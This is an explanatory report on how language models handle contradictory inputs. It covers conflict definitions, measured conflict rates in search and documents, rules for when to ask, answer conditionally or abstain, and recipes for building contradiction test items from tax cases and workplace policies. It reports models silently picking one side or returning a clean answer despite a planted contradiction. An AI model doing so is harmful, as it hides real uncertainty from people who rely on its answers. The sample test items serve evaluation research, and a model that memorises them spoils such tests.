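# How Language Models Handle Contradictory Inputs: Building the Tests, Reading the Errors and Repairing Them

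## What counts as a contradiction and what counts as unfamiliar input

Large language models often answer from text that a user or a search tool supplies, and that text sometimes contains contradictions. In one tax case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob earned nothing. According to one sentence in the file, the couple filed jointly that year, but according to another, they filed separately. When researchers asked how much tax Alice owed, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered $6,621.

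Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, built the case by adding one sentence to a file with no defects. In the original, the couple file separately and the correct answer is $6,621. Such an original is a **clean input**, and the altered copy is a **contradiction variant**. GPT-5 mini gave the same figure for the altered copy. Returning the clean input's answer when the input has become defective is called **answer preservation**. The figure may be right, if the couple did file separately, but the file doesn't establish that they did, and someone who receives only the number can't tell that the answer is uncertain. The output format left no room for a comment, but the model could have declined to answer, because it was instructed to return null if the facts did not determine an answer. It did return null when the researchers deleted Alice's income instead of adding the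 sentence.

### Contradictions and near-contradictions

A **contradiction** is a pair of statements that cannot both be true in the same situation, or a pair of rules that nobody could follow together in the same situation. "Alice and Bob file jointly" and "Alice and Bob file separately" don't contradict each other if they are about different years. Rules can contradict each other even though they are neither true nor false, as when a manual requires staff to delete a customer's records after thirty days and elsewhere requires them to keep the same records for a year.

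For a whole collection of documents, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, give a formal version. A fact $f$ is inconsistent with a collection $C$ if

$$\exists E \subseteq C \text{ such that } \mathrm{NLI}(E, f) = \text{Refutes}$$

Here NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The formula doesn't require the refutation to be in a single sentence. "File jointly" and "file separately" contradict each other directly, but if Bob stays single all year and also files jointly with Alice in the same file, finding the contradiction requires a tax rule. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a conflict explicit if it takes at most one step of inference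 to find and implicit if it takes at least two.

Two checks help before calling an input contradictory. A scoring guide in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) requires at least two comparable statements about the same fact. If there is only one, the conflict score is "not applicable" rather than a high mark for consistency. The second check, from a prompt in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), is whether the contradiction affects the answer. Two different birthplaces in Alice's file would be a real contradiction but would not change her tax.

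Several other defects look like contradictions. A missing fact is the easiest to distinguish from one. In the version of the case that omits the amount of Alice's income, the file contains only "Alice had income", so nothing contradicts anything else, but the question still can't be answered.

An outdated statement was once true. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage and got pages with 37, 38 and 35, depending on when each page appeared. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) covers the same problem in company files, with a set of test questions in which newer documents supersede facts in older ones. Without the dates, a reader could easily mistake an update for a contradiction or a contradiction for an update. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore planted contradictions only in categorical facts, such as marital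 status, because two conflicting incomes can pass for an update or an approximation.

Two sources that differ only in their level of detail do not contradict each other. One page gives the Titanic's sailing date as "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and another as "April 1912", and both are correct. Datasets label such cases differently. Cattan and colleagues class the Titanic dates as "no conflict", while Yang and colleagues use the category "granularity conflict" for compatible answers at different levels of detail, such as a broad syndrome and the specific pathogen behind it. Anyone who compares scores across the two datasets has to check what each one counts as a conflict.

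**Defeasible conflict** is the hardest case to distinguish from a contradiction. Two statements appear to clash, but both can hold once an exception or a further condition is known. Cattan and colleagues found the years 1933, 1937 and 1955 in search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" The full articles showed that the years referred to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. An exception can reconcile rules in the same way. For example, one policy can include both a ban on gifts and a clause that permits gifts under $50.

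Defeasible conflicts may well be the most common kind. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 88,617 medical and biological questions, each with two to four study abstracts, and had a language model label them. The labels included 44,769 conflicts that the study conditions explained, such as different cell types or patient groups, and 8,890 that the abstracts left unreconciled. This five-to-one ratio is rough, because a model assigned the labels and the team had picked topics with both positive and negative findings. Still, a tester who gathers apparent conflicts from real documents could end up with a test set in which "contradiction" is usually the wrong answer.

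Whether two findings count as a contradiction also depends on how much text the model has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' unreconciled cases, some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, a kidney enzyme, and others report that ANP inhibits it. The full papers might contain a condition that explains the difference, but the abstracts do not, and a model that sees only the abstracts should not invent one.

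### Where the two sides come from

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts by where the two conflicting claims come from. An **inter-context conflict** is between parts of the text given to the model, as in Alice's file. A **context-memory conflict** is between that text and what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a simple example, a prompt containing the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Sometimes the text is right and the model's memory is wrong. In an example from *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a passage correctly names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services, but the model's memory still has Andy Jassy in the post.

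The remaining category, intra-memory conflict, occurs within the model's own memory and shows up when the model answers two phrasings of the same question differently. Xu and colleagues attribute it largely to inconsistencies in the training data. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses their categories, classifying clashes between an AI agent's stored memories and its written procedures as inter-context conflicts.

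From here on, this report mainly covers inter-context conflict, which is easier to test because the contradiction is in the text whichever model reads it. A context-memory conflict exists only for a model that learned the opposing fact, so Xu and colleagues advise testers to select items that match each model's knowledge. The two kinds of conflict can mix. If one document gives Warsaw as Poland's capital and another gives London, a model can answer "Warsaw" from memory without comparing the documents. Test cases about invented people like Alice and Bob mostly avoid this problem, although published ones can end up in training data.

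### What makes an input unfamiliar

**Out-of-distribution input** differs in content, form or setting from a model's training material. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, noted how little researchers agreed on a formal definition and proposed one for classifiers, which are models that assign each input $x$ a label $y$. They split the representation of an input into semantic features $\phi_s$, which bear on the correct label, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not:

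$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

A background shift changes the setting but not the meaning of the task. When a system trained to judge film reviews receives book reviews, "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, and only "movie" changes to "book". A semantic shift changes which responses could be right, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora and colleagues classify them by the dominant shift.

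The distinction matters because neither of the two measures that Arora and colleagues tested detected both kinds of unfamiliar input well. They compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect detection. For news stories from categories absent in training, confidence scored 78.9 and perplexity 60.2. For film reviews that came from a different collection than the training reviews and differed in length, perplexity scored 97.9 and confidence 66.2. The models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were small, and the researchers knew exactly what they had trained them on. When a commercial developer keeps its model's training data private, a tester can only infer that an input is unfamiliar.

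A contradiction test can be unfamiliar to a model in two ways. The subject matter may be new, such as the tax code of an invented country, or the contradiction itself may be unusual. People who write manuals and tax files try not to contradict themselves, and when they describe a dispute they usually flag it with "however" or "by contrast". A model that has seen few unmarked contradictions may respond as though one of the conflicting sentences were absent. In the terms above, Alice's file would then be a semantic shift with almost no change of background, since one ordinary sentence changes the correct response from a number to a refusal.

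This second idea is a hypothesis to test, and one finding already narrows it. Semnani and colleagues sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, and confirmed by hand that 23 of them (about 3.3%) contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The true rate is probably higher because their search could miss cases. So contradictions do occur in training data, but many of these are between separate articles. Two incompatible statements close together with no comment may be rare.

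### Two kinds of writing and four abilities

**Compliance-style writing** applies rules to facts, as in tax calculations, policy checks and contract reviews. The result is often a single figure or verdict that another program reads, with no place to mention a conflict. **Report-style writing** combines several sources in a longer text, such as a summary, a research report or a due-diligence report on a company before a purchase. This gives the model room to set out both sides of a conflict, but it may still leave one out. **Silent selection** means using one side of a conflict without telling the reader that the other exists, and it can happen in either kind of writing.

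Handling a conflict well takes four abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

- Noticing is recognising that two statements conflict. Its measures are the **detection rate**, the share of contradictory inputs that a model flags as contradictory, and the **false-flag rate**, the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags.
- Reporting is telling the reader about the conflict. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) was already asking models to pinpoint the conflicting passages as well as identify that a conflict exists.
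- Resolving is working out which side the evidence favours.
- **Abstention** is declining to give the requested answer because the input does not settle it.

Whether a model notices a contradiction depends on the task. The strongest models in the tax study calculated without flagging most contradictions, yet flagged most of the same ones when asked only to check the file. Noticing a contradiction also does not ensure that a model will resolve it. Zhang and colleagues told eight models, among them GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, what type of conflict they faced and what rule to apply. On the unreconciled conflicts, the models still matched the expert-reviewed conclusion only 4.10% to 33.85% of the time, according to an **LLM judge**, a language model that grades another model's output. Even a correct choice can mislead, because it may come from **position bias**, in which the model gives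 a piece of evidence more or less weight depending on where it appears in the input.

Abstention is not always correct, either. The reviewers for Zhang and colleagues kept only unreconciled conflicts in which one conclusion had clearly better support, so a model that refused to choose failed. Refusing was the right response in Alice's case, but a reader can't tell from a bare null whether the file contradicts itself or lacks an income.

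Conflicting instructions, such as when an operator asks for English and a user asks for French, are a different problem from conflicting facts, because the question is whom the model should obey, not what is true.

### How often sources conflict

The usual estimate is that web search results give conflicting answers to about 25% of factual questions. It comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), in which Liu, Ning and colleagues took about 1,500 questions from AmbigQA, a public question set that labels which questions are unambiguous. They retrieved up to ten Google results for each question and asked human annotators, reading one result at a time, whether the answers differed. For 10% of the questions, the results gave at least three distinct answers.

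Liu and colleagues count a conflict whenever two results yield different answers, $a_i \neq a_j$, and they acknowledge that this includes pairs that do not strictly contradict each other. One annotator judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 examples, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). *ConflictScore* still cited the 25% figure in mid-2026.

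*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer figure from an audit of 256 answers by Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed the service's own correctness check. At least 53 of the answers (21%) rested on conflicting search results, and 32 of those did not acknowledge the conflict. The true share is probably higher, because the audit stopped at the first fault it found in each answer, so 112 answers with earlier faults, such as a missing citation, were not checked for conflict. Of the 144 that were checked, 37% rested on conflicting results. One service's answers cannot represent the whole web, but the result gives no reason to think the 2024 figure is too high for conflict in the loose sense.

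Much higher conflict rates need careful interpretation. In the dataset by Cattan and colleagues, 65% of 458 queries carry a conflict label, but the team chose queries likely to produce conflicts and warns against reading the share as a natural rate. The 65% also includes 115 queries whose answers were compatible and merely complementary. If those are not counted as conflicts, the share falls to 40%. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, measured something narrower. They ran 1,508 Google searches on pregnancy and baby care, and 22% brought up both an AI-written summary and an extract from a web page. The two answers were inconsistent in 33% of those cases.

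Contradictions are rarer under a stricter definition. Semnani and colleagues checked AmbigQA's answers against Wikipedia alone and found that 4.0% contradicted something there. Liu and colleagues, who used a looser definition and the open web, found 25%. At a rate of 4%, a tester who samples questions at random has to check about 25 to find one contradiction.

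## Deciding how the model should respond to a conflict

A tester has to decide which responses are acceptable before building any test, because the same output can be right for one kind of conflict and wrong for another. Cattan and colleagues, for example, judged it right for a model to report two sources' claims side by side when asked where the hot dog originated, because Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the origin of its sausage. They judged the same kind of answer wrong when the question was how many people have visited the International Space Station, because the lower figure was older.

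A tester who sees the outputs before deciding what counts as a correct response can also end up choosing the result. *MARO* (2026) evaluates systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, and one system hedged on questions that the reports could not answer. That system appears to abstain correctly if a hedge counts as abstention, but appears to answer unsupported questions with confidence if a hedge counts as an answer.

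### Four questions to ask about a conflict

Suppose the manual that requires staff both to delete a customer's records after thirty days and to keep them for a year counts both periods from the day the account closes. A customer closed an account on 1 March 2026, and an employee asks a model when to delete the records. Small changes to this case lead to different responses, and asking four questions in order determines which one to expect.

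1. Can both statements hold in one situation? They can if the thirty-day rule covers only call recordings and the one-year rule covers only invoices. The model should then give both periods, each with its type of record, and should not report a contradiction.
2. Does the conflict affect the answer? It doesn't if the account closed in March 2024 and the employee asks in December 2026 whether to delete the records now. The thirty-day rule demands deletion and the one-year rule no longer prevents it, so the answer is yes either way.
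3. Does date, authority or scope settle it? If the one-year page carries a later date and states that it replaces earlier retention rules, the model should answer that staff must keep the records until 1 March 2027. It should also mention the rule it set aside.
4. If nothing settles it, what can the reader do with the response? Depending on the reader, the model should ask, answer conditionally, present both sides or abstain.

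The first question is easy to rush. In the tax study by Sadowski and Chudziak, 21 of the 108 contradiction variants concerned dependents, with pairs such as "has a child" and "no dependents". Many of these pairs are defeasible conflicts, because a child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests of age, residency and support. When a model failed to flag one, the researchers could not tell whether it had missed a contradiction or had correctly found none.

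For the third question, lawyers have three rules of thumb: a higher-ranking rule overrides a lower one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. These don't always settle a conflict. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* gives the example of a ban on stopping cars in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights. The two conflict at a red light in front of a base, and neither is more specific, since each covers places the other does not. The rules of thumb can also disagree with each other, as when a recent blog post contradicts an older official notice. The tester therefore has to write down which rule of thumb takes priority and check that the input contains the date or rank the model needs to apply it.

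The fourth question has four exits:

- The model should ask if the employee is in a chat and probably knows which rule the department follows.
- If the employee can't reply but could look it up later, a conditional answer is better: delete on 31 March 2026 if the thirty-day rule governs, and no earlier than 1 March 2027 if the one-year rule does.
- Presenting both sides suits a dispute that no lookup would end. If two law firms have given the company opposite advice on retention, the model should report each firm's view and reasons.
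- The model should abstain if its output goes straight to a program that deletes files on the date it receives.

A model needs a further condition for asking, or it could ask about everything. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for model behavior, tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask "as appropriate". *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a more exact rule for ambiguous questions. The model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. If it can reliably give only one answer, it should give that one, and if it has none, it should abstain. The rule also applies to the manual, where the two retention rules lead to two definite dates.

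*EvidentialRAG* (2026) automates the choice with a single uncertainty score, $U$, and two thresholds:

$$\text{response} = \begin{cases} \text{direct answer}, & U < \tau_1 \\ \text{account of the disagreement}, & \tau_1 \le U < \tau_2 \\ \text{abstention}, & U \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

When the system abstains, it also explains what further evidence it would need. The weakness is that the thresholds don't account for who or what will use the answer, even though two evenly matched sources call for a different response in a chat than in a payroll program.

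### The categories in DRAGged into Conflicts

Cattan and colleagues sort the search results for a question into five categories and give each an expected response.

| Category | Example | Expected response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Every source names Zoroastrianism as Persia's religion before Islam | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | The biggest airport is King Fahd International by area and Atlanta by passengers | Combine the answers without framing them as a debate | 115 |
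| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Frankfurt and Vienna both claim the hot dog's sausage | Summarise the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | The space station had 258 visitors by May 2022 and 279 by March 2024 | Give the current figure; mentioning the older one is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | Sources date season 5 of *Prison Break* to April 4, 2017 and, wrongly, to May 30, 2017 | Disregard the wrong source | 5 |

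The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could plausibly agree with all the sources. This test is close to the first question above.

A response can contain the right answer and still fail. One model wrote that *Prison Break* premiered on April 4 and that the season "was released on May 30", trying to reconcile the correct date with a false one. Of the models the team tested, all from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode did best with an ordinary prompt, giving the expected kind of response to 68.3% of queries. When the sources held conflicting opinions, the share was only 36.2%. In the failures the researchers read, the model often presented a single viewpoint or favoured one. When the sources agreed or one was merely out of date, it often hedged instead of answering plainly.

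These categories leave some decisions to the tester. Cattan and colleagues wanted one general approach and chose a consolidated answer over clarifying questions, so none of the expected responses is a question or an abstention. A neutral summary of conflicting research would fail on the biomedical dataset by Zhang and colleagues, where a model has to choose the better-supported conclusion.

### The Cross-Source Evidence Grounding hierarchy

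Zhao and colleagues use a series of checks instead of categories. Their framework, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, takes a question, the retrieved documents and the model's answer through up to six steps:

1. The main claim cites a document that exists and is on topic.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources are independent. Two sites that reprint the same press release count as one.
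4. The answer acknowledges any substantive conflict among the retrieved sources.
5. The answer attributes each side of the conflict to its source. If the sources agree, the check is whether the answer stays within what they support, and the evaluation ends here.
6. The answer weighs the conflicting sources by authority, recency and internal consistency.

The evaluation stops at the first step the answer fails, and that step's number becomes the answer's label. A label of 7 means the answer passed every step it reached.

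The last three steps separate responses that a single pass-or-fail grade would group together. A response that ignores the conflict fails step 4, even if it happens to pick the right side. An answer like "Some sources say yes, others say no" passes step 4 but fails step 5, which requires the answer to name at least two conflicting sources and the position of each. The model passes step 6 if it names the source it relies on and gives a sound reason. It can also pass without choosing a source if it explains that the evidence is too weak to decide, names what is missing and avoids a confident conclusion.

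The grading instructions rank official regulatory documents first, followed by independent research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. They also favour newer sources for fast-changing facts, but give no rule for when the newer source has less authority. Zhao and colleagues call their authority labels operational rather than universal, and a tester in another field would need a different ranking.

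The two schemes differ on whether an answer should mention the conflict. Cattan and colleagues treat a plain "April 4, 2017" as the ideal answer. Under the hierarchy, it would probably fail at step 4 because it doesn't mention that the retrieved dates contradict each other. The shorter answer seems better for a television date, but the stricter standard is safer in a due-diligence report, since a buyer may want to know that one of the company's documents contains a false date.

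Whichever standard a tester adopts, the specification should treat whether the model discloses a conflict separately from which side it chooses. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. When the researchers asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. In ordinary tasks under the same instructions, half of the responses never mentioned it. Of the responses that an LLM judge labelled as compromises, 35% still leaned toward one role. The study tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting facts, but a model's report on conflicting facts could also appear balanced while favouring one side.

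### Abstaining or answering conditionally

Sadowski and Chudziak argue for strict abstention. They had the model answer with either a number or null, both to imitate a pipeline that computes the tax due from the model's output and to prevent vague wording from hiding whether the model noticed a problem.

A simple calculation supports this for software. Let $p$ be the probability that the model picks the correct side, $C$ the cost of a wrong number and $A$ the cost of sending the case to a person. Guessing is worthwhile only if

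$$(1-p)\,C < A$$

When nothing in the file indicates which number is right, $p$ is about one half, so guessing is cheaper than a manual check only if a wrong number costs less than twice as much as the check. A wrong tax bill will often cost more than that.

For human readers, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, prefer more informative responses. They assign these values to five ways of handling a problem that lacks a necessary fact:

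| Response | Value |
|---|---|
| Ask for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Answer conditionally, with the unknown as a variable | 0.6 |
| Abstain | 0.3 |
| Give a definite answer and state the assumption behind it | −0.3 |
| Invent the missing fact without saying so | −1.0 |

Asking comes first because it is the most direct way to get the missing information. A conditional answer preserves the useful reasoning without making anything up, and abstention is a safe fallback. Tong and colleagues chose the numbers to reflect a preference and did not derive them from measured consequences. They use the numbers both to train models and to score them.

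The ordering concerns missing facts, but most of it also applies to contradictions. A conditional answer may be easier to write for a contradiction, because it needs one result for each statement instead of a formula. It can still mislead if both statements are false, in which case only a question would reveal the truth.

The low value for stated assumptions is more debatable. The Model Spec guidelines listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." But an employee who reads "Assuming the thirty-day rule applies, delete on 31 March" won't learn that another page forbids deletion then. A tester could reasonably accept the assumption only if the answer also mentions the other rule.

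Asking the user about a conflict adds a turn, and it may also lead them to check the rest of the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. The questions were about preferences, so the effect may differ for conflicting facts.

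Abstention is unpopular with users. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 answers each. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, adding a short reason such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, the reason made no significant difference. Because participants preferred false answers to refusals, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a model should abstain, but it suggests that users may abandon a tool that abstains often.

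A conditional answer leaves the reader with work to do, and a program that expects one value can't use it. The output format also has to allow it. The models in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) had to "answer with only the full name". They detected more conflicts without that instruction but still missed a large majority. Even when a model has an explicit option to abstain, it may not use it. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), GPT-5-nano often chose "uncertain" when both conflicting specifications were written as text or in formal notation, but seldom when one consisted of input-output examples.

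A tester who controls the output format can avoid much of the dilemma. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has the model return its answer with a list of unresolved conflicts. A fixed check then rejects any answer that takes one side of a relevant conflict without listing it. If the output can only be a single number, strict abstention is the better rule. If a person will read the response, a question or a conditional answer is usually better.

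### A specification for one test item

This specification uses the manual from the start of the section, with an employee who can reply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clean input | Page 4: "Delete a customer's records thirty days after the account closes." The account closed on 1 March 2026. |
| Question | When should staff delete this customer's records? |
| Clean answer | 31 March 2026 |
| Added sentence | Page 19: "Keep all customer records for one year after the account closes." |
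| Conflict | On 31 March 2026, page 4 requires deletion and page 19 forbids it. |
| Type | Inter-context conflict; a contradiction between two rules. The pages have no dates, exceptions or difference in rank, so nothing in the input settles it. |
| Reader and format | An employee in a chat; free text |
| Acceptable responses | A question about which rule applies that mentions both rules; a conditional answer that gives 31 March 2026 under page 4 and no earlier than 1 March 2027 under page 19; an abstention that names both rules |
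| Unacceptable responses | Either date alone; "probably 31 March" or a stated assumption, if the response omits the other rule; a compromise date; "policies vary" without details; a bare refusal; an invented reason to prefer one page |
| Variant for software | The output field accepts a date or null, and only null is acceptable. |

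## Building contradictory versions of a clean input

The retention manual provides only one test item, and a model can get a single item right or wrong by luck. A usable test needs dozens of contradiction variants, all built the same way, so that each differs from its clean input only in the contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak's tax study is a good one to copy because they published their scripts and described the variants that went wrong.

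### The recipe from the tax study

1. Choose cases with known answers. The researchers took 91 short cases from SARA, a public test set on US federal tax law. Each case describes a taxpayer and asks for the tax due, which follows from the statute.
2. Extract the facts. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed the facts in each case and sorted them into numbers, such as income, and categories, such as marital status.
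3. Pick a fact that affects the answer. Fixed rules made this choice, not the model, and they picked only categories for which the researchers had prepared a contrary.
4. Write the contrary. The sentence came from a fixed table that maps "files jointly" to "files separately", for example.
5. Place it. The sentence went in word for word, at least one sentence away from the fact it contradicts and without hedging language. GPT-5-nano reworked only the text around it.
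6. Check the text automatically. Scripts confirmed that the exact sentence was there and looked for hedging, leftover prompt text and unexplained growth in length.
7. Review by hand. The researchers kept a variant only if the new sentence directly negated a stated fact, both statements were present and the conflict mattered to the calculation.

This left 108 contradiction variants from 59 of the 91 cases. Of the variants, 49 concern marital status, 38 filing status and 21 dependents. One case could supply up to five variants, so the variants aren't independent, and a tester who calculates a margin of error should resample whole cases.

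To test whether the models could abstain at all, the researchers also made 78 variants by having GPT-5-nano rewrite each case without a number needed for the calculation. They left out the other 13 cases because the answer could still be determined without the number, for instance when the only amounts available were zeros.

Alice and Bob's case shows all three versions:

| | Clean | Fact removed | Contradiction |
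|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's income in 2017 | $39,212 | "Alice had income" | $39,212 |
| Bob's income in 2017 | None | None | None |
| Filing status | "file separately" | "file separately" | "file jointly" and "file separately" |
| Correct response | $6,621 | null | null |
| GPT-5 mini's response | $6,621 | null | $6,621 |

Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge a weakness in this recipe. They removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, so comparing the two defects also means comparing two kinds of fact. Removing categories would have made the comparison fairer, but readers can often infer a missing category from the rest of the case.

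The clean cases may need checking too. When the researchers asked their six models to check the clean tax cases for problems, the models called 80% of the cases incomplete, citing missing facts such as age or itemised deductions, and a strict reader could agree. It helps to have such a reader check the clean inputs first, because otherwise a model may abstain on a variant for reasons unrelated to the contradiction.

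### Variants without a real or relevant contradiction

A later review removed eight of the 116 remaining variants, about 7%. In some, the new sentence merely restated the old one, as when "does not file jointly" appeared alongside "files separately". In others, it repeated what the story already implied, such as "not married" for a widow or someone whose divorce was final. The rest said that a taxpayer had no dependents when the only child in the file was someone else's.

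The scripts couldn't catch these errors because they checked only wording, not meaning. The rule table can't catch them either, because it looks up a contrary for one fact without taking the rest of the case into account. If the eight variants had stayed in the test, a model would have been penalised for answering correctly. One safeguard is to have a second reviewer try to describe a situation in which both statements hold. If the reviewer succeeds, the item is either a defeasible conflict or not a conflict.

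A contradiction can also be real but have no effect on the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, used GPT-4.1 to plant errors in maths problems. In one problem, Sarah spends $300 on books at $15 each and divides them equally among her four children. An added sentence states that both amounts are in euros. Each child gets five books in either currency, yet the researchers present DeepSeek-V3's answer of five as a failure. That is defensible because their study tested whether models point out flawed premises, but the problem would be a bad item in a test of whether contradictions make answers unreliable.

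To check relevance, the tester can work out the answer under each statement and record both. If the answers match, the tester should drop the item. The answers should also differ by more than the scoring tolerance, which was 10% in the tax study, so that the tester can tell which statement the model used.

### Seven edits for policy documents

Unlike tax cases, which mostly contain facts about people, policies and contracts contain rules. The most detailed set of edits for rules comes from *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies. The researchers wrote conflicting clauses for 100 policies from a local government body and 43 from the University of South Florida.

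| Type | Edit | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Invert an obligation | Staff must / must not report absences by phone |
| Numerical | Change a required value | Staff receive exactly 20 / 25 days of leave |
| Temporal | Shift a deadline | The expense form is due on the 5th / the 20th |
| Authority | Reassign final approval | The department head / the HR office has the final say on leave |
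| Process | Prescribe a different procedure for the same action | Staff request leave only online / only on paper |
| Specificity | Add a specific provision that conflicts with a general rule | All staff without exception may work from home / payroll staff may not |
| Permission or prohibition | Permit what the other clause prohibits | Staff may not / may accept gifts |

The researchers set a quota for each type so that easy negations would not dominate. They also labeled each pair obvious or subtle. An obvious pair contains an explicit negation or directly incompatible values, while recognizing a subtle pair requires reasoning about scope, authority or implied obligations. The local government set has 52 obvious and 48 subtle pairs, and the university set has 27 and 23.

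Specificity is the riskiest type of contradiction to write because the specific rule can look like an ordinary exception, as the payroll rule in the table would without the words "without exception". The CLASH definition therefore requires the specific provision to contradict the general rule and "not merely" narrow it.

Deadlines also need care, because it can be possible to meet two different ones. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) generated legal documents about an invented aerospace company. In one document the company will submit its compliance reports by 30 March, and in another by 15 April. Human annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, but a company that files on 29 March meets both deadlines. The due dates still differ, so the item works if the question is whether a report filed on 10 April is late, but not if it is whether the company may file on 29 March.

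### Inserting, replacing and rewording

The tax study keeps the original sentence and adds one that contradicts it. Replacing the original instead creates a contradiction only if the document states or implies the same fact somewhere else. If "file separately" became "file jointly" in Alice's file, and nothing else indicated her filing status, the file would still be consistent but would have a different correct answer.

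*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) used both methods on news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts. GPT-4 picked statements from each document and wrote a contradictory version of each. It tended to change only a few words, so the researchers also asked it to reword the contradictory version. They tried both wordings as insertions and as replacements, and kept the most fluent result that passed their checks. Of the 449 contradictory documents in the final dataset, 271 came from replacement and 178 from insertion.

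Testers also choose how far apart to place the two conflicting statements. Li, Raheja and Kumar recorded whether the two were in the same sentence, up to four sentences apart or further apart. In CLASH, about half the conflicting clauses went into the same document as the original and the rest into a different policy. The researchers reworded the clauses they put in a different policy to match its vocabulary, so that a simple search for shared words would not pair them with the originals. The models confirmed fewer of these pairs, but because the distance and the wording changed together, it's unclear which made them harder. Varying one at a time would separate the two effects.

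An added clause can also contradict text other than its intended target. On the local government policies, the first stage of the CLASH system proposed 490 suspicious pairs. In 184 of them, it matched a clause from a planted pair with something other than its intended partner, and As Sami and colleagues counted these as neither hits nor false alarms. This avoids penalizing a system for finding a real contradiction that nobody planted, but it also leaves any mistakes among the 184 uncounted. Li, Raheja and Kumar used a simpler rule. When a model had to list the sentences most likely to show the contradiction, it passed if the list included the altered sentence, because removing that sentence would restore consistency.

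### What the automatic checks can and can't catch

If the new sentence reads oddly, a model may react to the style instead of the contradiction. Both ContraDoc and LegalWiz guard against this with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. Mantravadi and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2 before and after adding a contradiction. They allowed it to rise by up to 5% when both sides of the contradiction were in one document and up to 7.5% when they were in two documents, and they rejected any document with a perplexity above 22.

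These limits are looser than they look, because perplexity averages over the whole document. Suppose a tester adds a 20-token sentence to a 1,000-token document, and its tokens are on average ten times less probable than those in the rest of the text. The document's perplexity is multiplied by $10^{20/1020}$, an increase of about 4.6%, so a very strange sentence would pass. It makes sense to measure the new sentence and its neighbours separately. Li, Raheja and Kumar did a similar check, also using BERT, an older language model, to test whether the altered sentence plausibly followed the one before it and led into the one after it.

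Human review can test whether a contradiction is valid and whether readers notice it, and a tester should keep these two questions separate. The ContraDoc annotators saw the two conflicting sentences highlighted and judged whether the contradiction was valid. The LegalWiz reviewers who rated the finished documents noticed the contradiction in only 43% of cases. Mantravadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but a low rate could also mean that some weren't real. Ruling that out requires showing reviewers both sentences.

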